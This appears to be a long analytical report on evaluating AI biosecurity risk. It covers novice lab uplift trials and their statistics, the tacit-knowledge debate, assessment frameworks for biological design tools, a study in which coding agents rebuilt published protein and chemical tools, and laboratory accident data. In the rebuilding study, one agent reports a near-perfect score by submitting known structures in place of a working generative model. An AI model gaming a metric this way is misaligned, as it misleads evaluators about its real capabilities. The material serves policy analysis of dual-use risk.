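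They calculated afterwards that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% power to detect a tripling. From a success rate of 6.6%, doubling the odds gives about 12% and tripling them about 17%. So if AI had raised the success rate to 12%, the trial would have failed to detect it nearly two times in three. By the standard formula, detecting an increase of that size four times out of five would take more than 300 people per group.

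As a ratio, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that interval, models would raise the success rate by about ten percentage points, the same increase Righetti assumed for science graduates in the calculation where expected deaths rose sevenfold. The trial therefore makes a very large effect on beginners unlikely for mid-2025 models, but it does not rule out an effect big enough to matter. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, has been fairly open about this uncertainty.

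### Progress on intermediate steps

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in molecular cloning. They then fitted a statistical model to each task and estimated a probability of 80.9% to 96.4%, depending on the task, that people with AI tended to get further.

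These are posterior probabilities, which combine the data with the model's assumptions. They correspond to odds of between about four to one and 27 to one that AI helped, but they don't measure how much it helped. The 21 out of 22 result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are in sequence and a group that gets ahead early will usually still be ahead a few steps later.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues decided to run another analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is the most likely explanation for these results together. People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

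Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Copying someone's hand movements from a video is easier than following a written description of them.

People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. The heaviest user generated 1.4 million tokens (the units of text that models process), while some people hardly used the models. Four in ten never uploaded a picture, although an expert would often ask to see a picture of a failing experiment. Hong and colleagues suggest that better-trained users might have benefited more from the same models.

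### Which forecasts were wrong

The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Five of the 76 people in the internet group finished, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 14% for the true rate, so 12% was a reasonable forecast. The interval for the AI group is about 2% to 13%, too far below 27% for chance to explain the difference. The forecasters greatly overestimated how much a chatbot would help beginners.

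After learning the results, the same people predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, that is the difference between about five successes and six, so a repeat of the same size could not show which of these forecasts was more accurate. The forecasters also seem to have changed their forecasts a lot on the basis of nine successes. If newer models have since fixed whatever caused the poor result, 7% could be much too low.

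### Clumsy hands or bad advice

In November 2026 researchers at SecureBio and RAND published evidence that this had happened. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the molecular cloning task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to make some choices that depended entirely on analysis at a computer. A language model ought to be good at advising on such choices.

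Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, and 12 succeeded. On those figures, 44 people knew what to do but failed to do it, which looks like a severe shortage of practical skill.

However, the notebooks show that many of the 56 had asked for several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. When Rodriguez and colleagues counted only the people whose choices could have worked, they found 29.

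| Stage | People | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | |
| Made workable choices before the hands-on stage | 29 | 31 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

More people therefore failed before the hands-on stage than during it. The success rate was 20% among the 60 people who requested materials, but 41% among the 29 who had a chance of succeeding. The transcripts suggest that the models' answers often led to the bad choices, and Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models frequently gave wrong answers on this task.

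The 41% success rate is for the 29 people who made workable choices, and it would be a mistake to apply it to everyone. Those 29 may also have been better at practical work, since people who are careful at a computer are probably careful at a bench. If so, fewer than 41% of the other 31 would have succeeded with perfect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that they cannot know this and describe 41% as how high the rate "could be".

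The counting method may also skew the figure, because Rodriguez and colleagues classified people by their last attempt. Someone who chose well, failed at the bench and then switched to a worse choice would count as having chosen badly, not as having failed in practice. The counts alone do not show how often this happened, but the transcripts might.

If the 41% did apply to all 60, good advice would have raised the number of successes from 12 to about 25, or from 16% to 32% of the whole AI group. That would be a large improvement on one task, but it would have done less for the core sequence as a whole, because the sequence also requires virus production, and only 18% of the group succeeded at that.

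The models' errors are a good explanation of why AI failed to help, but they did not make cloning much harder than it already was. The internet group had no chatbot to mislead it, and its success rate of 18% was about the same as the AI group's.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The newer models also respond much better to vague or badly written prompts, which beginners tend to write. These findings are about the quality of the models' advice. Nobody has given these models to a new group of beginners and counted the samples that pass. But the findings remove one reason to expect the 2025 result to hold for current models, and Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find greater uplift.

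### The argument over tacit knowledge

The Los Alamos researchers assume that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, usually stops untrained people from succeeding at biology work. If they are right, a model could answer every exam question correctly and still be of limited use to a beginner. Governments and companies could then be somewhat reassured if beginners using a high-scoring model still did poorly in the laboratory.

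Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio dispute this view in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that "tacit knowledge" covers several kinds of know-how that differ greatly in difficulty. "Weak" tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady, practised hand, and "communal" tacit knowledge belongs to a team whose members each know a part.

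Jia and colleagues care more about how long each skill takes to learn. Simple manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Carrying out a whole procedure in the right order, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Adapting a method to new conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last skill is a barrier to beginners, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They point out that US universities award more than 130,000 degrees in biology a year and that even secondary school students do competent laboratory work.

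In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) conclude that models could already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon. They held long conversations with three models from 2024 about recovering a virus and judged the guidance accurate. They also cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to make a large bomb. They argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

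The Active Site trial's results partly support each side. In the internet group, 55% of people succeeded at cell culture without a mentor or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard for beginners because it depends on clean technique and recognizing healthy cells, which people usually learn from a mentor. About four in five people also passed the warm-up. These results support Jia and colleagues' claim that people can learn basic skills in weeks.

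The trial's other results give less support to Jia and colleagues' argument. Only about 6% of participants completed all three core tasks, and even among the 29 people with workable choices for molecular cloning, 17 did not succeed. Students who earn biology degrees have teachers, classmates and several years, so the number of graduates is weak evidence of what a person can learn alone. However, the trial gave participants about four weeks' worth of hours, while Jia and colleagues' scale allows weeks to months for learning to carry out a procedure, so the trial neither confirms nor refutes the slower part of the scale.

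The conclusion that Brent and McKelvey draw from their conversations does not fit the trial well. Participants had newer models without the usual filters, and still received a good deal of wrong advice. This is probably because Brent and McKelvey know biology, so they could ask precise questions and recognise good answers. Their conversations showed what a model can tell an informed person. Their historical example is harder to dismiss, because it concerns one unusually determined man, while a trial measures the results of a group of paid students. Someone who could work for a year and had no intention of giving up might do much better than the average participant, with or without AI.

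Participants in the trial also did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous piece of work, all of which matter to both sides. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that anyone could do these things. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that readers should treat safety evaluations like any other experiment and separate what was measured from the claims it supports. By that standard, the trial measured whether mid-2025 models helped beginners with separate tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, and they helped at most a little. The reanalysis suggests that the models' knowledge was a larger part of the problem than most people had assumed. Mak co-wrote both the reanalysis and the essay on the tacit knowledge "myth", so the reanalysis is not quite an independent check on the essay, but anyone who doubts the counts can compare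 them with the notebooks if Active Site allows it.

### Rich description or large trials

The two teams drew nearly opposite lessons about method. The Los Alamos researchers concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests do "not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They prefer to record each person's mistakes at each stage in detail, and they treat observations of how people use the AI as being as important as the numbers. A table of passes and failures would have missed the red-button problem, for example.

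They also offer a rule of thumb for choosing the number of participants. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, the group with AI should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. This confuses the chance of quitting with the chance of success. Even if each person had a 1% chance of success, a group of 100 would include at least one success only about 63% of the time.

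One of the Active Site trial's organisers made the case for large randomised trials in a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The trial surprised most experts, which is a good sign that they needed it. It also settled a long argument about how well beginners do without AI, so future results can be compared with that baseline. A purely descriptive study can't do either of these things. Someone who watched only the AI group would have seen people asking for materials sooner and getting further through the steps, and could easily have concluded that the models helped a great deal.

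The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. According to METR's post, the main shortage is skilled staff, since a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Speed is also a difficulty, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out during the eight weeks of the trial. The post therefore proposes running large trials about every six months alongside the quicker tests companies run for each release.

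The two sides of the dispute partly agree. The Los Alamos researchers also recommend one or more large experiments, perhaps run by a consortium, to find out exactly where uplift occurs, followed by cheaper tests based on the findings. The most informative result so far came from combining the two methods. The randomised comparison established that the models had not helped much, and a close reading of transcripts and notebooks showed why. That reading was possible only because Active Site had kept detailed records of 153 people.

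According to METR's post, nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world. They could understate it, because participants may be slow to learn how to use a new model and other companies can take months to build tools that make it more useful. But an attacker would not have a stocked laboratory or a safety officer, so the trials could also overstate it.

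### Results since the trial

No one appears to have published a repeat of the Active Site trial with 2026 models, although Active Site says it is committed to repeating it. The main contrary evidence, which is thin, comes from the UK AI Security Institute. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, beginners in the institute's internal studies managed difficult laboratory work with a language model's help. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the work would previously have been out of reach for them.

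Both statements date from December 2025, before Active Site published its results. The findings could all be correct, since the tasks, the models and the amount of training may have differed. But success with a model does not by itself show uplift. Four people in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks with AI, and anyone who had not seen the internet group's results could have cited this as proof that chatbots make hard laboratory work possible for beginners.

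There is a larger gap in the evidence about experienced scientists. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the Active Site trial, argues that the more important question is how much AI helps people who already have training. No public laboratory trial seems to answer it. According to METR's post, trials with experts would probably be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to score original research.

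Automation may change what the trials need to measure. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and operate the instruments. The person making the request needs much less practical skill, because the system's builders have already supplied it. Staff still had to prepare and restock supplies, deal with some equipment failures and interpret some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve living cells, and Turner points out that they did not test whether a beginner could use the system to do dangerous work.

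## Assessing specialised biological and chemical design models

A biological AI tool usually returns a sequence, a structure or a number, so assessors can't test it with written questions like those in the Virology Capabilities Test. A trial with beginners would mostly show that they don't know how to run the tool. Assessors have therefore relied more on reading about these tools than on testing them.

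### Designs on a screen, used by specialists

In 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) asked how developers should assess chemical and biological models. In its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that evaluators cannot use question sets, the most common test for chatbots, on models that don't produce ordinary language.

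*AI and Biorisk*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes AI-enabled designs as "digital predictions". To turn one into a physical hazard, someone still has to make it and find out whether it works. A tool that scores well on past measurements can be wrong about a new design, and only laboratory work can show whether it is. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, by Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, used harmless stand-ins to study the risks of AI-designed proteins.

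Most people who use these tools have scientific training, so the main concern is that AI could increase the maximum harm they can cause. Batalis and Venkatram contrast this with the usual concern about chatbots, that they could instruct non-experts. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, calls design tools "a different threat surface" for much the same reason. General-purpose agents may make this distinction less clear. Lee, Worland and colleagues began to examine that possibility in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*

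Developers have also built a great many tools and release many of them openly, according to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026). For *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, Epoch AI searched for models released since September 2024 and filtered roughly 34,000 results. No institute could test models on that scale one by one. Policy work has also concentrated on chatbots. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), devotes 19 pages of its prevention chapter to general-purpose models and four to the governance of biological AI tools.

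### The complaint in *Science*

In 2026 researchers from six universities, including Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford, complained in the journal *Science* that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments. According to Bettelheim and Owens, the researchers added that other parts of life science research would not tolerate this. The comparison is fair for laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, which normally needs approval in advance, but less so for most computational biology, where scientists have long published software without seeking approval.

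Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that no one had yet published a third-party biosecurity assessment of a biological AI model. By then, more than 100 people, including many academic developers and two of the paper's authors, had signed a voluntary commitment to evaluate their systems before release.

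Pannu and colleagues see this partly as a problem of incentives. Academics are under pressure to publish, and a precaution does little good if only one group takes it. A large AI company has staff who test models before release, while a university laboratory may have only the people who built the tool, and they may have no training in biosecurity.

Johns Hopkins researchers contributed to the *Science* article and the 2024 paper, and their center wrote the response to the US institute. The three documents are therefore better read as one developing position than as three independent findings.

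The main counter-argument, that restrictions burden useful research, also predates the *Science* article. In their response to the 2024 request, Batalis and Venkatram warned that it is hard to say which biological data are risky enough to restrict. Public health scientists use pathogen genomes to follow circulating variants, and drug developers use toxicity data to find the candidates with the fewest side effects. A model trained on less data may perform worse at its intended task. It may also fail to avoid a class of harmful molecules that was left out of its training data.

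These are good objections to restricting data, but they don't apply to assessment, because a developer could assess a model, find nothing alarming and release all of it. Batalis and Venkatram also accept that officials might be able to define a small set of especially sensitive data, such as specific genetic elements from already regulated pathogens. Their disagreement with Johns Hopkins is largely about how much data to restrict beyond that set.

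### Reviewing a tool without running it

Since nobody can test every tool, assessors need a cheap way to decide which ones deserve attention. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposed looking closely at any biological model that meets one of three conditions:

- Its developers claim that it has a capability of concern.
- Its developers trained it on highly sensitive biological data.
- Its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, a threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order.

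An assessor can check all three conditions from documents if the developer is honest and has published enough. The first relies on scientists having good reason to advertise what a new tool can do, although a developer who wanted to avoid scrutiny could describe the tool more modestly. The second depends on knowing what was in the training data, and the center wanted the government to develop ways of checking this. The third, a threshold for computing power, is the easiest to apply but also the crudest, because computing power reflects a model's size and cost rather than its subject. The center said officials would have to revise the threshold as training became more efficient.

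The center recommended that tools meeting a condition undergo further review and a standard set of tests. The government or a third party would maintain the tests so that each small laboratory would not have to design its own. Testing would start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic, because evaluators lack the resources to test for every possible harm. Pannu and colleagues agree, and would count such harm whether or not it was intended.

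Expert rating is a second way to assess tools from the outside. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced a Global Risk Index of biological AI tools. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a hackathon paper by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, describes the index as rating tools on their misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability. All three matter, because a powerful tool that only its inventors can run poses a different problem from a slightly weaker one that anyone can download.

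The index does not disclose which tools reached the final stage of its assessment. This is sensible, because a ranked public list would also help someone looking for a tool to misuse. But it means outside scientists can't dispute a rating, and a university deciding whether to host a tool can't look one up. RAND has since followed the index with an observatory, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Regular updates should help, since a tool's maturity rating can go out of date in months.

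The third approach leaves assessment to the developers' own institution. Universities already review some laboratory research for dual-use concerns, and *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks when using artificial intelligence* (Hattab, 2026) adapts that process to biological AI. The adapted process has three phases: identifying a possible concern, weighing risks against benefits, and repeated review leading to a decision. Hattab acknowledges that people still dispute how much AI lowers the barriers to misuse.

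Local reviewers can raise concerns while a project is still a proposal and easy to change. However, they may be the developers' colleagues, in a department that benefits from a well-cited release. The larger problem is that repeated review works better for experiments, which a committee can stop, than for downloadable models, because copies remain in circulation even if the committee changes its mind after an open release.

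### Can a performance test measure danger?

The Johns Hopkins and Georgetown responses draw different conclusions from the fact that a biological model's useful and dangerous abilities overlap.

Batalis and Venkatram use the example of a model that makes proteins more stable. The physics of stability is the same for a research protein, a medicine and a toxin, so a model that can stabilise the first two can also stabilise the third. An assessor learns almost nothing by asking whether such a model is dual-use, because the answer is always yes. A reassuring result is also hard to interpret, because a model that fails to design a harmful molecule may just be bad at designing molecules.

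The Johns Hopkins center sees the overlap as an opportunity to use tests that developers already run to show that their models work. If useful and harmful performance go together, these tests can also indicate how dangerous a model might be. Developers know the tests and want to do well on them, so separate tests for danger may not always be necessary.

The center's main example is ESM3, a protein model. Its developers compared a version trained without potentially concerning viral data with one trained on the full data. Leaving out the data made the model worse at predicting the effects of changes to viral proteins, without unduly harming its performance on other proteins. This partly answers the Georgetown objection, because testing both kinds of protein let the developers distinguish a model that lacked one ability from a model that was poor at everything. They did not learn whether the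 complete version was dangerous.

Batalis and Venkatram also separate what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For a design tool, a test of what people can do might measure which users can work with it effectively and whether it changes their decisions. Nearly all the published ideas for testing design tools cover what the model can do. A trial with users would need experienced scientists, and the public laboratory trials have not included them.

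### RAND's "if-then" framework

On 8 December 2026 RAND published *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a proposal for acting on the results of such assessments. Lee and five co-authors (2026) argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in the technology, and that current governance cannot respond to a new hazardous capability in near real time.

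The framework lists hazardous capabilities that biological tools might have, sets risk thresholds, and matches the capabilities to policy responses. Some of these responses are preparations that policymakers can make before a capability emerges. For example, a hypothetical rule might be that if a tool's predictions of a certain hazardous property agree with laboratory results more than 80% of the time, its developer may offer it only to vetted users.

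This differs from both 2024 responses. The Johns Hopkins computing threshold would subject a very large model to scrutiny regardless of what it could do, whereas a capability threshold would exempt a large model that was harmless. That should appeal to people who share the Georgetown concern about burdening ordinary research. But it requires governments to specify which capabilities warrant scrutiny, and Batalis and Venkatram thought in 2024 that it was still unclear which questions evaluators should answer about the safety of these models.

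Specialists at workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured frameworks that tie concrete triggers to responses agreed in advance. The US National Academies had also recommended an "if-then" strategy in 2025, with more emphasis on data. Under that version, the collection of an important dataset would prompt monitoring for the capability it might make possible.

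The emphasis on data addresses a timing problem. A rule triggered by a capability works only if someone measures the capability early enough to act, since vetting a model's users achieves little once a laboratory has put the model online. Either someone would have to test the tool before release, which developers often don't do, according to the *Science* paper, or governments would have to rely on an earlier sign, such as a new dataset. No agency is committed to carrying out the response such a rule would require, because RAND initiated the project itself and funded it from investment income and donations.

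### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Developers of a hazardous tool can publish a paper about it but keep the software private, or give it only to approved users. Until recently, restricting access in this way was a substantial barrier, because rebuilding a complex tool took experts a lot of work. For example, dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, which retrained the protein model AlphaFold2 from scratch.

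In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio published *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well four coding agents could recreate selected functions of three published tools. ProteinMPNN proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures. The third is an unnamed commercial tool for designing drug-like molecules, and its code has never been public.

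Each agent worked without internet access and had 12 hours, one graphics chip and training data. In half the attempts it also had the full paper describing the tool, and in the other half only the abstract. The researchers ran three attempts for each combination, 72 in all. They scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's result on one measure, so 100% means the two did equally well on it. The table gives the average of the three attempts.

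| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract only | ProteinMPNN, full paper | Closed chemical tool, full paper | RFdiffusion3, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 100.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 99.5% | 99.6% (not a real rebuild) |
| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 67.9% | 76.7% | 99.9% | 18.2% |

The agents did well on the two simpler tools and failed on the most complex one. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score for RFdiffusion3 is misleading because the agent submitted a collection of known protein structures instead of a model that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% on its best attempt with the paper, but its structures lacked a feature that nearly all of the original tool's structures have. Muthupandiyan and colleagues count none of the 24 attempts as a clear success.

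The failure on RFdiffusion3 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the original training code also scored zero when the researchers ran it unadjusted within the same limits. Twelve hours on one chip may be too little for that tool. For ProteinMPNN, the original code reached 89% under the same limits, so three of the four agents did at least as well working from the paper as they would have done by running that code.

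An agent can score above 100% without having built a better tool, because the agents worked towards a single number while the original developers had wider aims. This matters most for the closed chemical tool, which is the closest of the three to a tool whose developer restricts access. Its score is the share of outputs that are valid chemical structures. Every agent got close to the maximum, but a valid structure can be useless as a drug, so the result shows little about whether the rebuilt tool could replace the original.

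ProteinMPNN was a harder test for the agents, but its code has been public since 2022 and they may have seen it in training. An AI system that checked the transcripts found clear or suggestive signs of remembered details in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts, compared with three of 24 for the closed tool. The closed tool's results are the least affected by memory, but it was also the easiest test, so the best evidence of skill comes from the tool that the agents were most likely to remember. Testing them on a difficult tool that is new to them would give much clearer evidence of their skill.

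An attempt cost an average of $13 for the chemical tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3, or about $1,500 for all 72 attempts. At these prices, a person could make many attempts and keep the best. Refusals by one company's model would not stop everyone. Claude Fable 5 refused the task, but the two open-weight agents, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, did not.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code "does not by itself assure control over access" to what a tool can do. Withholding details of the method may not add much protection. Access to the full paper raised the average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5% to 92.2% but made no consistent difference for the other tools. The computing threshold that Johns Hopkins proposed would not help with tools this small, since 12 hours on one chip uses thousands of times less computing than the threshold.

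Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that governments and developers explore controls on training data, but they gave the agents this data in every attempt, so they did not test whether the agents would fail without it. In a companion study of open protein models, AISI found that removing hazardous data before training is effective and selective, but the effect may not last if others train the model further. Data may be one of the few things a developer can still usefully withhold, so the Georgetown warning about the downsides of restricting it is more pressing than it was in 2024.

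### How much of this covers chemistry

There is less public evidence about chemical design models than about biological ones. The 2024 request covered both, but the Johns Hopkins center confined its recommendations to biology. RAND's index, observatory and if-then framework all concern biological tools. Only one of the nine categories in Epoch AI's survey is specifically about designing small molecules. The closed tool in the rebuilding study is chemical, but the study did not examine whether it could be used to cause harm.

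*Dual use of artificial intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a 2022 paper cited by Hattab, is the best-known chemical case. It reported that software for finding medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. The researchers did not make any of these molecules, so the paper is evidence about the software's predictions and does not measure how hard the remaining work would be.

Chemical hazards have been assessed more in chatbots than in specialised design models. The UK AI Security Institute, which mainly tests general-purpose models, includes chemistry questions, and Amazon's large planning exercise graded chemical plans as well as biological ones. Laboratory evidence on chemistry is scarcer. Los Alamos and Active Site both ran their trials with beginners in biology, and a model's ability to help with growing cells is weak evidence that it can help with a chemical reaction.

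The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, has a scientific advisory board that follows new technology. The board's advice can help governments decide what to investigate, but it does not replace measurements of particular models. The US government's AI testing centre has a remit that includes chemical weapons and can work with the national laboratories, so officials may know considerably more than they have published.

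Part of the imbalance is deliberate. Poisons do not spread from person to person, so assessors who prioritise pandemics will put chemistry second, as the security experts surveyed in 2026 did. But risk also depends on likelihood, and Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin, not with its biological weapons.

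## Environmental hazards: accidental releases and pollution from data centres

AI could damage the environment through accidental releases from laboratories that use it and pollution from the data centres that run it. Environmental regulators have assessed physical harm for decades, and their methods apply to both.

### How regulators assess a chemical

An environmental risk assessment usually has four steps. Hazard identification establishes what harm a substance can do, such as killing fish. Dose-response assessment measures how the harm changes with the amount. Exposure assessment estimates how much of the substance will reach a river, the soil or the air. Risk characterisation puts these results together, often as a ratio called the risk quotient:

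risk quotient = predicted environmental concentration ÷ predicted no-effect concentration

A quotient below 1 means the expected concentration is lower than the level assessors consider harmless. If it is above 1, regulators normally ask for better data or limit the chemical's use.

The European Union's 2002 assessment of nonylphenol, a chemical used to make industrial detergents, is a typical example. In the most sensitive long-term test, 3.3 micrograms per litre reduced the growth of algae by 10%. The assessors divided this figure by 10, because a few laboratory species cannot represent everything living in a river, and got a no-effect concentration of 0.33 micrograms per litre. They predicted a background concentration of about 0.6 micrograms per litre in surface water, so the quotient was about 1.8. The EU restricted many uses of nonylphenol the following year.

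The predicted concentration was less than a fifth of the one that had slowed the algae's growth, and the quotient of 1.8 exceeded 1 only because of the safety factor of 10. The quotient does not mean that harm is 1.8 times as likely. Assessors use larger safety factors when they have less data, so a high quotient can result from a lack of data as well as from danger.

This method suits steady emissions, because assessors can estimate how much of a pollutant comes out. For accidents, they also have to estimate how often one will happen.

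### More experiments, newer users and automated laboratories

The number of accidents depends on how much work people do and how safely they do it:

expected accidents per year = experiments per year × accidents per experiment

AI could change both the number of experiments and the accident rate per experiment. If it tripled the number of experiments while automation halved the accident rate, the total number of accidents would rise by half, even though each experiment would be safer.

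Some evidence suggests that AI-assisted biology is growing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, almost as many released in 2023–2024 as in the previous four years combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* adds that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote researchers, can cut the time some research takes from months to hours. Neither finding measures how many experiments are run, and a downloaded tool may never lead to laboratory work.

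AI may also lead people to attempt experiments they would not otherwise have tried. A chatbot that helps them get a result may not teach them when to stop or how to dispose of the waste.

Automation should prevent some accidents, such as workers catching infections from needles. But CNAS (2024), a US security think tank, warned that automated laboratories could have the same problems as other complex automated systems, and that competition could lead companies and countries to put speed before safety. A robot that measures something wrongly can repeat the mistake in many experiments overnight. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) notes that autonomous laboratories could raise the risk of accidents, depending on how people deploy them.

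These are forecasts, and specialists disagree about them. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium told the US government in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) that opinions varied on how worrying it was to connect AI to automated laboratories. It recommended research based on case studies, "even if they are hypothetical", which suggests that there were few real cases to study.

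Engineers have begun to design protections. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, in which AI chooses experiments and robots carry them out. For biological work, it includes compulsory decontamination between operations, robots that clean themselves, and pressure differences that help contain organisms. The system would also log its actions, which should make accidents easier to investigate than if investigators had to rely on a technician's memory. The framework can't establish how often accidents would happen, which would require running such a laboratory and counting them.

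### GovAI's case for biosafety

In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (GovAI, August 2026), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on deliberate misuse and should give more attention to accidents and errors.

They start from the long record of laboratory accidents, in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes, and argue that AI is making advanced biological work possible for more people, which may raise the total number of accidents. They are particularly concerned about "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, who mean no harm but may handle dangerous materials outside the usual safety systems.

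Past accidents are well documented, but the claim that AI will lead to more of them is an inference, and GovAI describes it as a possibility. The inference is reasonable, since more people doing more ambitious work would normally have more accidents unless the work also became safer.

Sudarshan and Hersman also argue that biosafety measures can help prevent misuse. A laboratory that trains its staff, tracks its materials and reports near misses is more likely to notice someone doing unauthorised work. They present biosafety as a foundation for measures against deliberate catastrophe, not a replacement for them.

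They give priority to four measures:

- Developers would require proof of biosafety standards before giving people managed access to models with high-risk biological abilities.
- A central registry would collect incidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
- Insurers, funders and investors would take biosafety standards into account.
- Self-driving laboratories would have physical containment standards, including conditions under which an experiment must stop for review.

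The access requirement's weakness is that it would work best on the people GovAI is least worried about. A university can easily get a certificate, but a hobbyist probably can't and could use an open-weight model instead. The registry seems more useful because it could eventually replace some of the inference with data.

### What accident records can establish

*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory incidents around the world between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Procedural errors by staff accounted for 69.3%. The incidents included escapes of the SARS virus from high-containment laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China.

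Most accidents have much smaller consequences. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that US authorities received 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved laboratory-acquired infections, with no deaths and no spread to others. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates work with particularly dangerous pathogens and toxins. According to its *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic* (2025), none of the incidents that US laboratories reported to it in 2024 caused a significant risk to public health or agriculture.

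These counts are probably too low. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found that no existing list of such events was complete, partly because the lists rely on people reporting their own accidents.

Canada has some of the best records of laboratory exposures, because licensed facilities must report them for all but the least dangerous pathogens. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, counted 71 confirmed incidents affecting 132 people. One infection was confirmed and two were suspected. Human factors, such as cutting corners or losing concentration, contributed to 62% of the incidents.

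The Canadian rate was 67.5 incidents per 1,000 licences in 2024, up from 61.5 in 2023 and an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023. The difference from the earlier average was not statistically significant (p = 0.099), and Tran and colleagues did not include the use of AI among the variables they analysed, so these data are not evidence that AI raised the rate.

A moderate effect of AI would be hard to detect in such data. At the earlier average rate, Canada's 1,052 licences would have produced about 58 incidents in 2024. If incidents are independent, chance alone could move that number up or down by 15. AI would have to increase incidents by about a quarter before one year's total stood out, and investigators would still have to determine whether AI was the cause.

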